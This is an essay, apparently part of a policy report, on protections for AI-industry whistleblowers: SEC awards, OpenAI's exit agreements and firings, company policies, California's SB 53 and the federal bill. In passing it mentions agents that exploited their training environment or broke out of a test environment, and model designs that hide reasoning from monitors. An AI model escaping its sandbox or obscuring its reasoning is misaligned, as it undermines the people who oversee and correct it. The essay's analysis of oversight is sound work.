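The average SEC whistleblower award varies widely from year to year because a few large cases dominate it. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that the average had never been smaller. By the end of the fiscal year, it was about $2.4 million, nearly twice the 2025 average. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026) nevertheless thinks the SEC is becoming stingier.

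The SEC will probably have less money to award to whistleblowers in the future, because it brought only 348 enforcement actions in 2026, down from 784 in 2023. If the SEC decides not to pursue a company, the person who reported it earns nothing, however accurate the tip was.

The Justice Department is trying smaller, quicker payments. A program it announced in October 2026 offers $10,000 to $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges (Ray and Kuprovska, 2026, *What To Know About DOJ's Fast-Track Whistleblower Awards*).

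Whether rewards attract false claims depends on what counts as false. The two prolific tipsters show that a program can attract a huge number of junk tips, although nobody has shown that they did it for money. The SEC turned down 275 people who applied for awards in fiscal 2025, nearly six times as many as it paid. The reasons it lists include that a tip played no part in the case, but such a tip can still be true. It also barred five people from the program, which it can do to anyone who files three or more frivolous claims for awards.

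Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare, where rewards are available, than in other industries. Their own counts give 43% for healthcare, though the paper prints 37%, and 58% for other industries. But these were shareholders' lawsuits, not whistleblowers' reports, so they are weak evidence of whether whistleblowers make things up. Dey and colleagues' finding that the government joined a larger share of cases is more relevant. A false tip mostly wastes the staff's time, since the SEC pays only when its own case succeeds. Wasted time could still be a serious problem for a small AI regulator, and whistleblower lawyers say AI is now driving a surge of tips (Jarvis 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*).

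### Stock options and silence

Companies can also give employees a financial reason to keep quiet by granting them stock options. A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, so its value rises with the share price. An employee with many options loses money if a fraud comes out and the share price falls.

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines companies that were sued over false financial reports. It compares the stock options they gave ordinary staff with grants at similar companies and with their own grants in other years. According to Fortune (2017), the sample covered 663 firms from 1996 to 2011, and these firms issued 14% more options during the periods of alleged misreporting. The gap in raw averages was larger, with options equal to about 2.5% of all shares at these firms and 1.6% at similar companies.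 Among the misreporting firms, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid accusations from whistleblowers.

This is consistent with managers buying silence, but it doesn't prove it. A company may exaggerate its profits and hand out options for the same reason, such as growing fast and wanting to hire. Comparing a company with itself in other years helps only if its growth was similar in those years. The companies with fewer whistleblowers may also have had frauds that were less obvious. A published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects".

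Equity might even make employees more likely to report fraud. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that people with a long-term stake should want to stop a fraud before it gets out of control. Results described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) also suggest that outside monitors examine a company's financial reporting more closely when its ordinary staff receive a lot of equity.

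### AI staff with valuable shares and rare skills

Suppose an AI researcher owns $10 million of shares in their employer. In the 216 fraud cases, share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the exposure. A 20% fall would cost the researcher $2 million. For an SEC-style award to cover that loss, the company would have to pay between $6.7 million and $20 million in penalties, depending on the award's percentage. If the company also fired the researcher, they would probably lose any shares that had not yet vested.

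Penalties in AI cases may be far smaller. The federal road safety regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million over its crash reports, so an award of 10–30% would be $150,000 to $450,000. That might well have tempted the contractor who photographed the scene, but $450,000 is about a month's pay for a star researcher earning $5 million a year. Many dangerous decisions at AI developers also break no law, so there would be no penalty to share.

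AI developers give equity to most of their technical staff to recruit them, so generous grants are not a sign that a developer has something to hide. The shares could still keep people quiet, though exposing a safety problem may not hurt the share price as much as exposing false accounts does. Some researchers also believe that a disaster would make their shares worthless, which gives them a strong long-term reason to speak up.

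For AI researchers who want to keep training frontier models or influencing their company's decisions, keeping their names secret is probably worth more than a reward or the right to sue. Their skills are scarce and they can find another well-paid job within weeks, so the fear that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos measured should be weak among them. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a researcher who wants to keep doing that work needs one of them to hire a known whistleblower. The staff who talked to Gladstone were afraid of losing influence over their company's decisions, which a job elsewhere would not restore.

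Data-center technicians and contractors are much more like the workers in these studies. They have less equity and need their next paycheck, and an award of a few hundred thousand dollars could replace years of income. A regulator with a modest budget for rewards and legal help would get more reports by spending it on technicians and contractors, although they know much less about what the models can do.

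## OpenAI's exit agreements and the disputes that followed

Employees who own shares in their company have a reason to keep quiet while they work there, and OpenAI's contracts gave them a reason to keep quiet after they left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat within days of a news report about it. Several developers now promise in their policies to protect staff who raise concerns. AI staff have also become much more outspoken, although most of what they say in public would be of little use to an investigator.

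### Sign or lose the shares

Technical staff at AI developers get much of their pay as equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, after they have worked for a certain time. People who leave early normally lose their unvested equity but keep what has vested. In a letter that the news site Vox published, however, OpenAI told departing staff that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity.

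The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper had seen the agreement. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it forbade former employees to criticize OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", and they would break it just by admitting that it existed. LawAI points out that the ban covered criticism based entirely on public facts, so OpenAI could not justify it as a way to protect trade secrets. Business Insider reported that an employment lawyer called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

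The ban on mentioning the agreement would have been a particular problem for an interviewer. Someone who says "my contract doesn't let me discuss that" tells the interviewer there is a contract to ask for. Former OpenAI employees who had signed could not safely say even that, and outsiders could easily have taken their silence for contentment.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). This left Kokotajlo much freer to talk than colleagues who had signed. A regulator that relied on former employees in early 2024 would therefore have heard mostly from people willing to risk large sums, who may not have been typical of those who left.

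Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologized for the provision and said he had not known about it. Vox then published documents signed by senior executives. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman was among the executives who had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Business Insider dates the document with Altman's signature to April 10, 2023.

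Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign a lot of what their lawyers give them. If he didn't know about it, a regulator who asked him whether former staff could speak freely would have received a sincere but wrong answer. Anyone who had recently left knew the right answer but was forbidden to give it, so the regulator would have done better to demand a copy of the contract.

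The claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is probably true, but it is a weak defense because a company never has to carry out a threat if everyone obeys it.

OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. By August, a spokesperson was saying that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

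### "A Right to Warn"

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report illegal acts, did not help the signatories because many of the dangers they feared were not illegal. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

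The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity
- to create an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- to let current and former staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
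- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. It also said it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company hotline would meet only part of the second demand, which also covered regulators and an independent organization.

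The fourth demand was the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed. Executives reasonably fear that an engineer who got no reply for a month might publish details that a competitor could use. Reporting confidentially to a regulator largely avoids this problem, because the official can hear the secret without publishing it.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers revealed that they had complained to the SEC about the company's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements. Their seven-page letter accused OpenAI of breaking the law that protects people who report to the SEC, according to NM Political Report's *Luján, others, request info on OpenAI allegations*. Insiders said the agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop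 anyone from doing so, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

Anyone with the contracts could have checked who was right. Senator Chuck Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for them twice that July but had not received them by August 1, according to the Press Herald story. Grassley then wrote to Altman. An agency with subpoena power could have compelled OpenAI to produce the contracts.

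### What the policies promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, asked companies what their policies covered. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, preferred not to say. The table shows the other four companies' answers.

| | Had it published a policy? | Which concerns did it cover? | Did it protect staff who told outsiders? |
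|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Breaches of the law or the company's safety framework, other credible dangers, and pressure to compromise on safety | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Partly (a public code of conduct and several internal policies) | All of these, and misleading statements about AI | Yes |
| Anthropic | Not yet | The same as Google DeepMind | Yes |
| xAI | No | Breaches of the law | Only if they told a competent regulator |

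The differences in the third column could matter a lot. If xAI had released a model without following its own safety framework, its policy might not have protected an employee who reported it, because such a release may not break any law. OpenAI's policy covered that case but did not explicitly protect reports of misleading statements made to regulators or the public about AI. Cruise's staff would have needed that protection to report that colleagues had left the dragging out of a briefing.

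Only three companies said clearly in their answers whom they protected. One listed current employees and contractors. The other two also listed former employees, academic partners, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower. All three included contractors, who were among the best witnesses at Cruise. In an earlier round of answers, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), one company said it gave contractors and former employees only limited protection against retaliation.

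OpenAI chose the broadest option on telling outsiders, but the clause it cited protects only disclosures to an agency "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations". A government body that tests models but doesn't enforce anything might not count, and neither would a journalist or METR. OpenAI also told the institute that its confidentiality clauses could restrict what people say in public, though not what they tell regulators. It no longer had non-disparagement clauses, except where the company and an employee had each promised not to criticize the other.

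These are companies' descriptions of their own rules, and even good rules may not work well in practice. Transformer criticized OpenAI's policy for being vague about protection and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI can also dismiss most of its staff at any time without giving a reason, so they might not want to rely on a vague promise of protection.

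The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has campaigned for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. It also wants them to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to each one. The second request is more useful, because a policy can look excellent on paper even if everyone is too frightened to use it. The nuclear regulator already publishes similar figures for the allegations it receives.

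One AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not name the company to Transformer because AIWI was still trying to work with it. Other developers were more receptive. Anthropic was about to publish its policy in late 2025, and The Information later reported that OpenAI had updated its own policy after Anthropic took similar steps.

### Asking staff whether they speak up

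AIWI has also designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people speaking up and how their company handles reports. The core questions take five minutes, and respondents can skip any of them, including the one about where they work. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results but does not plan to rank the companies, so staff have less reason to make their employer look good.

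AIWI has to keep impostors out of its survey without learning who anyone is, so it asks about trivial details that only an insider would know and looks for suspicious patterns in how people fill in the form. It promises "no metadata collection" at the top of the survey page but says further down that it monitors metadata on survey completion. The explanation may well be harmless, but an engineer nervous enough to read the small print could reasonably close the page, and AIWI most needs responses from people like that. A regulator would have to word its own promises more carefully.

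A less careful poll got more attention in October 2026. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers polled said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

The 82% figure is very weak evidence of whether a researcher at OpenAI would talk to an official. The poll came from a marketing agency, and its question combined worries about safety with worries about a model's capability or accuracy. Someone who did not challenge an inflated accuracy figure would count the same as someone who ignored a dangerous test result. "AI workers" could also include many people who have never worked at a frontier developer.

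### Fired for leaking or for speaking up

In several disputes, OpenAI has fired someone who worked on safety, and the two sides have disagreed about why. In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo about the company's security. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI cited the memo as the reason it fired him rather than warning him.

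In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company said Beiermeister had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which Beiermeister denied (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*). OpenAI also said the departure was unrelated to any concerns Beiermeister had raised.

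Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom is AIWI's founder, stress that the dismissal came within weeks of Beiermeister's objections. The timing is suspicious, but it isn't strong evidence on its own, because an executive whose job is to object to risky products will nearly always have objected to something recently. Beiermeister was also a senior manager, so the case is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI treats its engineers.

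The most important case for regulators began in September 2026. A news site had reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, and the company wanted to find the leaker. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times, security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Investigators suspected that information had gone to Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. They found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings.

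The researchers say they received no written explanation, and they describe three different spoken ones. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* collects them:

- Korbak heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He had been OpenAI's contact for METR's investigation and wrote that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations.
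- Wang heard that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. They had been pressing OpenAI to avoid designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and Korbak believes this was the real reason for his dismissal.

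OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to a breach beyond what the three had described but did not specify it. The company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company had no problem with the email access itself.

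Some evidence supports OpenAI's version. The three had criticized the industry in public for weeks and kept their jobs. On September 11, for example, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. There had also been a real leak. But OpenAI could have used the leak investigation to get rid of persistent critics, and it has published nothing that rules this out.

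OpenAI may have good legal reasons for not discussing former employees, but its remaining staff can't avoid repeating a mistake if nobody tells them what it was. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but at least some OpenAI staff have probably become more cautious. Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

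The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Anthropic had just done something similar, telling staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, one of which was the design of its models. A written list like this protects employees much better than an unwritten norm. But it would also have kept METR from getting information about model design, the subject that most worried Korbak and his colleagues, because the new designs made the reasoning harder to monitor.

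The phone searches also matter for regulators, because an official's promise never to reveal a source won't help if the company finds the conversation on the source's phone. Disappearing messages would hide what was said, but Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI held their use of such messages against them. If officials met sources in person, during a visit that many other employees also had to attend, the company would have much less to find.

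### Signing, resigning and telling secrets

AI staff can speak up most easily as a group. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help slow the pace of AI development, according to Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*. By September the letter had 1,386 signatures. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, one of the signatories, Wang, guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. Her guess implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000 people.

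That is about 100 times as many signatures as "A Right to Warn" attracted, but the two letters asked for different things. The 2024 letter accused companies of silencing their staff, while the 2026 letter asked the government for help with a problem all the companies shared. Within two months, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown. A company would also find it awkward to punish a tenth of its staff. The 2026 letter is good evidence that many employees are worried, but it doesn't show that any of them would tell an official about a skipped safety test.

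Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up the chance of equity when he left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months and needed to stay for six to receive any equity, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. His warning could therefore have cost him money if it had hurt OpenAI's value, which makes it a little more credible.

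Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, but it contained little for a regulator to investigate because his concern was about what companies might do in the future. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that pressure to win the race would lead companies to cut corners.

Coxon's colleagues were not surprised. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was correct and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Anthropic responded that it would keep testing its models aggressively and was interested in working with the industry on the pace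 of releases. At Anthropic, at least, a senior researcher could apparently make an alarming forecast in public and keep his job. An official who had asked staff for their opinions before September would probably have heard much the same.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI was a missed opportunity to interview the person who had led the writing of the safety reports that the company publishes with each major model. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He wanted AI companies to learn from safety experts in other fields, and he wanted better science on how models behave when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding models back when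 it needed to slow down.

The essay was about OpenAI's culture, and readers can't check claims about culture against a document. But the person in charge of the safety reports should know which test results arrived too late to include, what earlier drafts said and who asked for changes. That information would probably include trade secrets, so the person could not publish it in a magazine but could give it to a regulator, who could then ask OpenAI for the drafts.

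Some insiders do reveal secrets, but to journalists. In November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far stronger than those on the market. According to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026), the Axios report said many employees no longer believed the most powerful models could be released safely. The sources may not all have been employees, but any current employees among them were taking a risk that signing the July letter did not involve, since a company can fire someone for revealing what it has not released.

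Most of these people seem to want their names kept secret. AIWI has collected 22 accounts of insiders who spoke up at frontier AI and big technology companies, and 16 are anonymous. A regulator can offer to keep a name secret, as a reporter does, and can also demand the company's records to check the story. However, Transformer's writer, who has worked with many whistleblowers, finds that they usually go to the press only after official channels have failed them. AI staff whose company's internal channels have failed them may need persuading to try a regulator.

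## Laws that protect AI employees who disclose

AI companies can rewrite their own whistleblowing policies, so a law gives employees firmer protection. But "A Right to Warn" points out that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help people who report dangers that aren't illegal. For example, no federal law requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, so an engineer who reports that the company skipped such a test may not be reporting any violation.

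US federal law protects some people who report dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when they come from government employees. Separate laws protect nuclear workers and people in a few other hazardous industries. Protection for AI employees depends mostly on where they work. California passed a law to protect them in 2025, Congress has been considering a bill since the same year, and the EU extended its general whistleblower law to AI in August 2026.

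### What Californians can report

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large" developers and have extra duties. In January, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI as a large developer from public information, but others have almost certainly qualified since.

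The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives special protection to a "covered employee". This is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a harmful theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that injures someone. Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public even if the company has broken no law. But the danger has to come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model also has to do one of three things:

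- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks a court could include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. At OpenAI, the on-call security staff who saw the alert in June 2026 would probably qualify. The researchers who built the training run in which agents learned to exploit their surroundings might not, although they were best placed to know how the problem began.

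Even the on-call staff might not have been protected if they had reported the alert as a danger. They would have needed reasonable cause to believe it pointed to a possible disaster on the scale the law describes, and few people would conclude that from one strange alert.

The second kind of report that SB 53 protects, a report that the developer violated the act, is probably more useful. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Before SB 53, a company that released a model without following its own safety policy might not have broken any law. Now an employee can report this as a violation without having to predict how many people will die. The same applies if the company made a materially misleading statement about following its framework.

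The company still writes the framework, though, and can make it vague. If it promises only to "take a holistic view of emerging risks" rather than to "test for biological risks before release," staff have almost nothing to report. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 protects covered employees who go to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own boss or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "attorney general" means California's or the federal one. This makes little difference, because the federal attorney general is a federal authority. It matters more that a member of Congress may not count as a federal authority. The law does not cover disclosures to journalists or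 outside evaluators such as METR, so it would not protect someone whom OpenAI fired solely for telling METR about a danger.

LawAI notes that the attorney general's office has no clear mandate to act against a danger that breaks no law. A covered employee could therefore be fully protected when reporting an alarming but legal test result, even if nobody has the power to act on the report.

### The internal channel and the remedies

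SB 53 requires large developers to set up an internal process for covered employees to raise concerns anonymously. The company must send the person who raised the concern an update every month. At least once a quarter, it must also show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except for anyone the report accuses. This will make it harder for directors to say later that they had not heard about a problem.

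LawAI expects companies to be able to work out who sent many of the anonymous reports, particularly if only a small safety team can use the channel, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. An employee needs only "good faith" to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" there is a danger or violation to be protected from retaliation. Someone could therefore use the channel properly to report a sincere but poorly supported worry, and then lose their job without a claim under SB 53 if the company identified them.

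Developers also have to tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to them once a year. A company that writes only to covered employees has to decide who they are. Its decision could help settle disputes over the definition, because the company would struggle to convince a court that an engineer who was sent the notice didn't qualify.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee first has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor, meaning one of possibly several reasons for the company's action. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. Under this rule, Thiokol would have had to prove that it would have transferred Allan McDonald even if he had not spoken up at the hearing, and pointing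 to its reorganization would not have been enough.

I don't expect this rule to help much, because Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same one and very few employees win under it. SB 53 may help more by getting employees relief sooner. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing to do so would scare other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. A researcher who gets their job back in a month still knows what is going on inside the company, unlike one who wins damages after three years.

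Experts disagree about what an employee can recover under SB 53. The law mentions only court orders and attorney's fees, and Luskin predicts expensive litigation over what else is available. LawAI thinks the ordinary remedies in California's labor code apply, including damages. The code also allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

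### The September amendments

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the bill passed, amendments narrowed the protections to covered employees and restricted what they could report. San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the changes. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details, and his office later said it was "unable to answer these questions". The Senate committee released letters about the bill but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

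Some early supporters were unhappy with the result. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, said the narrower definition threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that employees would need "a crystal ball" to show that a problem would cause so much damage.

An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof. But AI staff often have good evidence that something is wrong and little idea how bad it could get. If an engineer thinks a model might cause 30 deaths, or 500 deaths in separate incidents, that risk falls outside the definition. LawAI says that no other whistleblower law has a threshold like this.

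Under the statute, employees who qualify for protection can report a catastrophic danger before it hurts anyone. San Francisco Public Press also reported that staff would usually have protection only after a safety problem had hurt someone, but the statute doesn't support this. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve harm that has already happened, but that definition determines which employees qualify, not what they can report. Wiener was right when he told the newspaper he thought the law covered reports "before or after" harm.

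As the newspaper pointed out, workers in aviation, car manufacturing and railroads already had protection for reporting dangers that break no law, and theirs covers contractors. That made his claim that such protection was a "very bold new step" weaker.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. He also said AI companies were reasonably worried about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes "in public or in private".

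His point about secrets is a better argument against letting every contractor talk to the press than against letting them talk to the attorney general, because California's public records law exempts covered employees' reports, and officials have to weigh trade secrets before passing a report on. Letting more people report would probably produce more weak complaints, which an office with few AI experts could struggle to sort. The state dealt with that by excluding contractors, who do much of the industry's safety testing, when it might have done better to hire experts.

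The attorney general must publish anonymized figures on covered employees' reports every year, starting on January 1, 2027. If there are very few reports, the amendments may be part of the reason, though it will be difficult to separate their effect from everything else that discourages employees from reporting.

### Employees outside the safety team

California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the labor code, still protects employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover. According to the text on FindLaw, it applies to any employee who gives a government agency or a superior information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of a law or regulation. SB 53 created new rules for developers, so these employees also have more violations to report. For example, a data-center technician who learns that the company skipped a test promised in its framework can tell the attorney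 general under section 1102.5 without being a covered employee under SB 53.

Employees can also be protected when they are wrong about the law. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, a California appeals court upheld a claim from a worker who had misunderstood a statute, because section 1102.5 protects reasonable mistakes. This matters for engineers, who will often know exactly what happened but not whether it was legal.

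The older law also stops an employer from punishing an employee for something a relative reported. This partly makes up for SB 53's lack of protection for family members, which LawAI criticizes because couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

This law has two serious limits. It generally doesn't cover contractors, although a worker whom a staffing agency employs and places at a developer may have protection against both companies. It also doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's whistleblower rules have no such exception. So if a safety researcher and a technician give the attorney general the same confidential test results, the developer may be able to fire the technician much more easily.

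### New York and Illinois

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, relies on the state's existing whistleblower law to protect AI staff. In most respects that law is better for them than SB 53. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without requiring a minimum number of deaths. However, people normally have to tell their employer first and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. They can skip this step in some cases, for example if the danger is imminent and serious or if they reasonably expect a supervisor to destroy evidence.

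Since January 2025, Illinois's general whistleblower law has protected employees who believe in good faith that a practice poses a substantial and specific danger, whether or not it is illegal. New York has a similar rule, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states. Illinois also has its own frontier AI law.

Congress may override parts of these state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, who helped write the package, hoped in September for a November committee hearing on the safety bill and possibly a December floor vote on the package.

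A general employment law like section 1102.5 would probably remain in force despite this. But if a federal law removed the duty to follow a published framework and put nothing equivalent in its place, skipping a test would no longer be a violation. Most Californian employees would then lose their protection for reporting a skipped test, even though the whistleblower law itself had not changed.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

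Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors. The original version already included contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues praise a later version for adding them. The bill would apply to any employer, so it could also protect a hospital nurse who reported a dangerous AI diagnostic tool.

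The text published by the U.S. Senate covers two kinds of information. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. The employees' warning to Gladstone that their lab couldn't stop a sophisticated thief would fit this definition well. Under SB 53, those employees would have to show a catastrophic risk or a broken rule.

The second is an "AI violation", which the bill defines to include a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This definition would close the gap for dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues argue that "substantial and specific danger" is well understood, since federal employees have relied on the phrase for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe for it to apply.

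Courts have required more than a worry, however. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. It said a danger should not count if it could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions. A judge might well say the same of Jacob Coxon's warning that competition would lead companies to cut corners. An engineer who had watched an agent break out of its test environment would have a far better case.

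The bill would protect people who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, Congress or someone with authority inside the company. Like SB 53, it wouldn't protect disclosures to the public.

As under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days, unless the employee had caused the delay in bad faith. The employee could ask for a jury in federal court. The burden of proof is the same as in SB 53. In a 2024 Sarbanes-Oxley case, the Supreme Court held that employees do not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate, and that reasoning would probably apply here.

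Under the federal AI whistleblower bill, an employee would have 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor and could sue only after doing so. The 90-day deadline comes from an aviation whistleblower law, whose procedures the bill adopts for complaints. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but in the bill that period applies to the lawsuit. An engineer who relied on the six-year figure and waited four months to call a lawyer might have no case.

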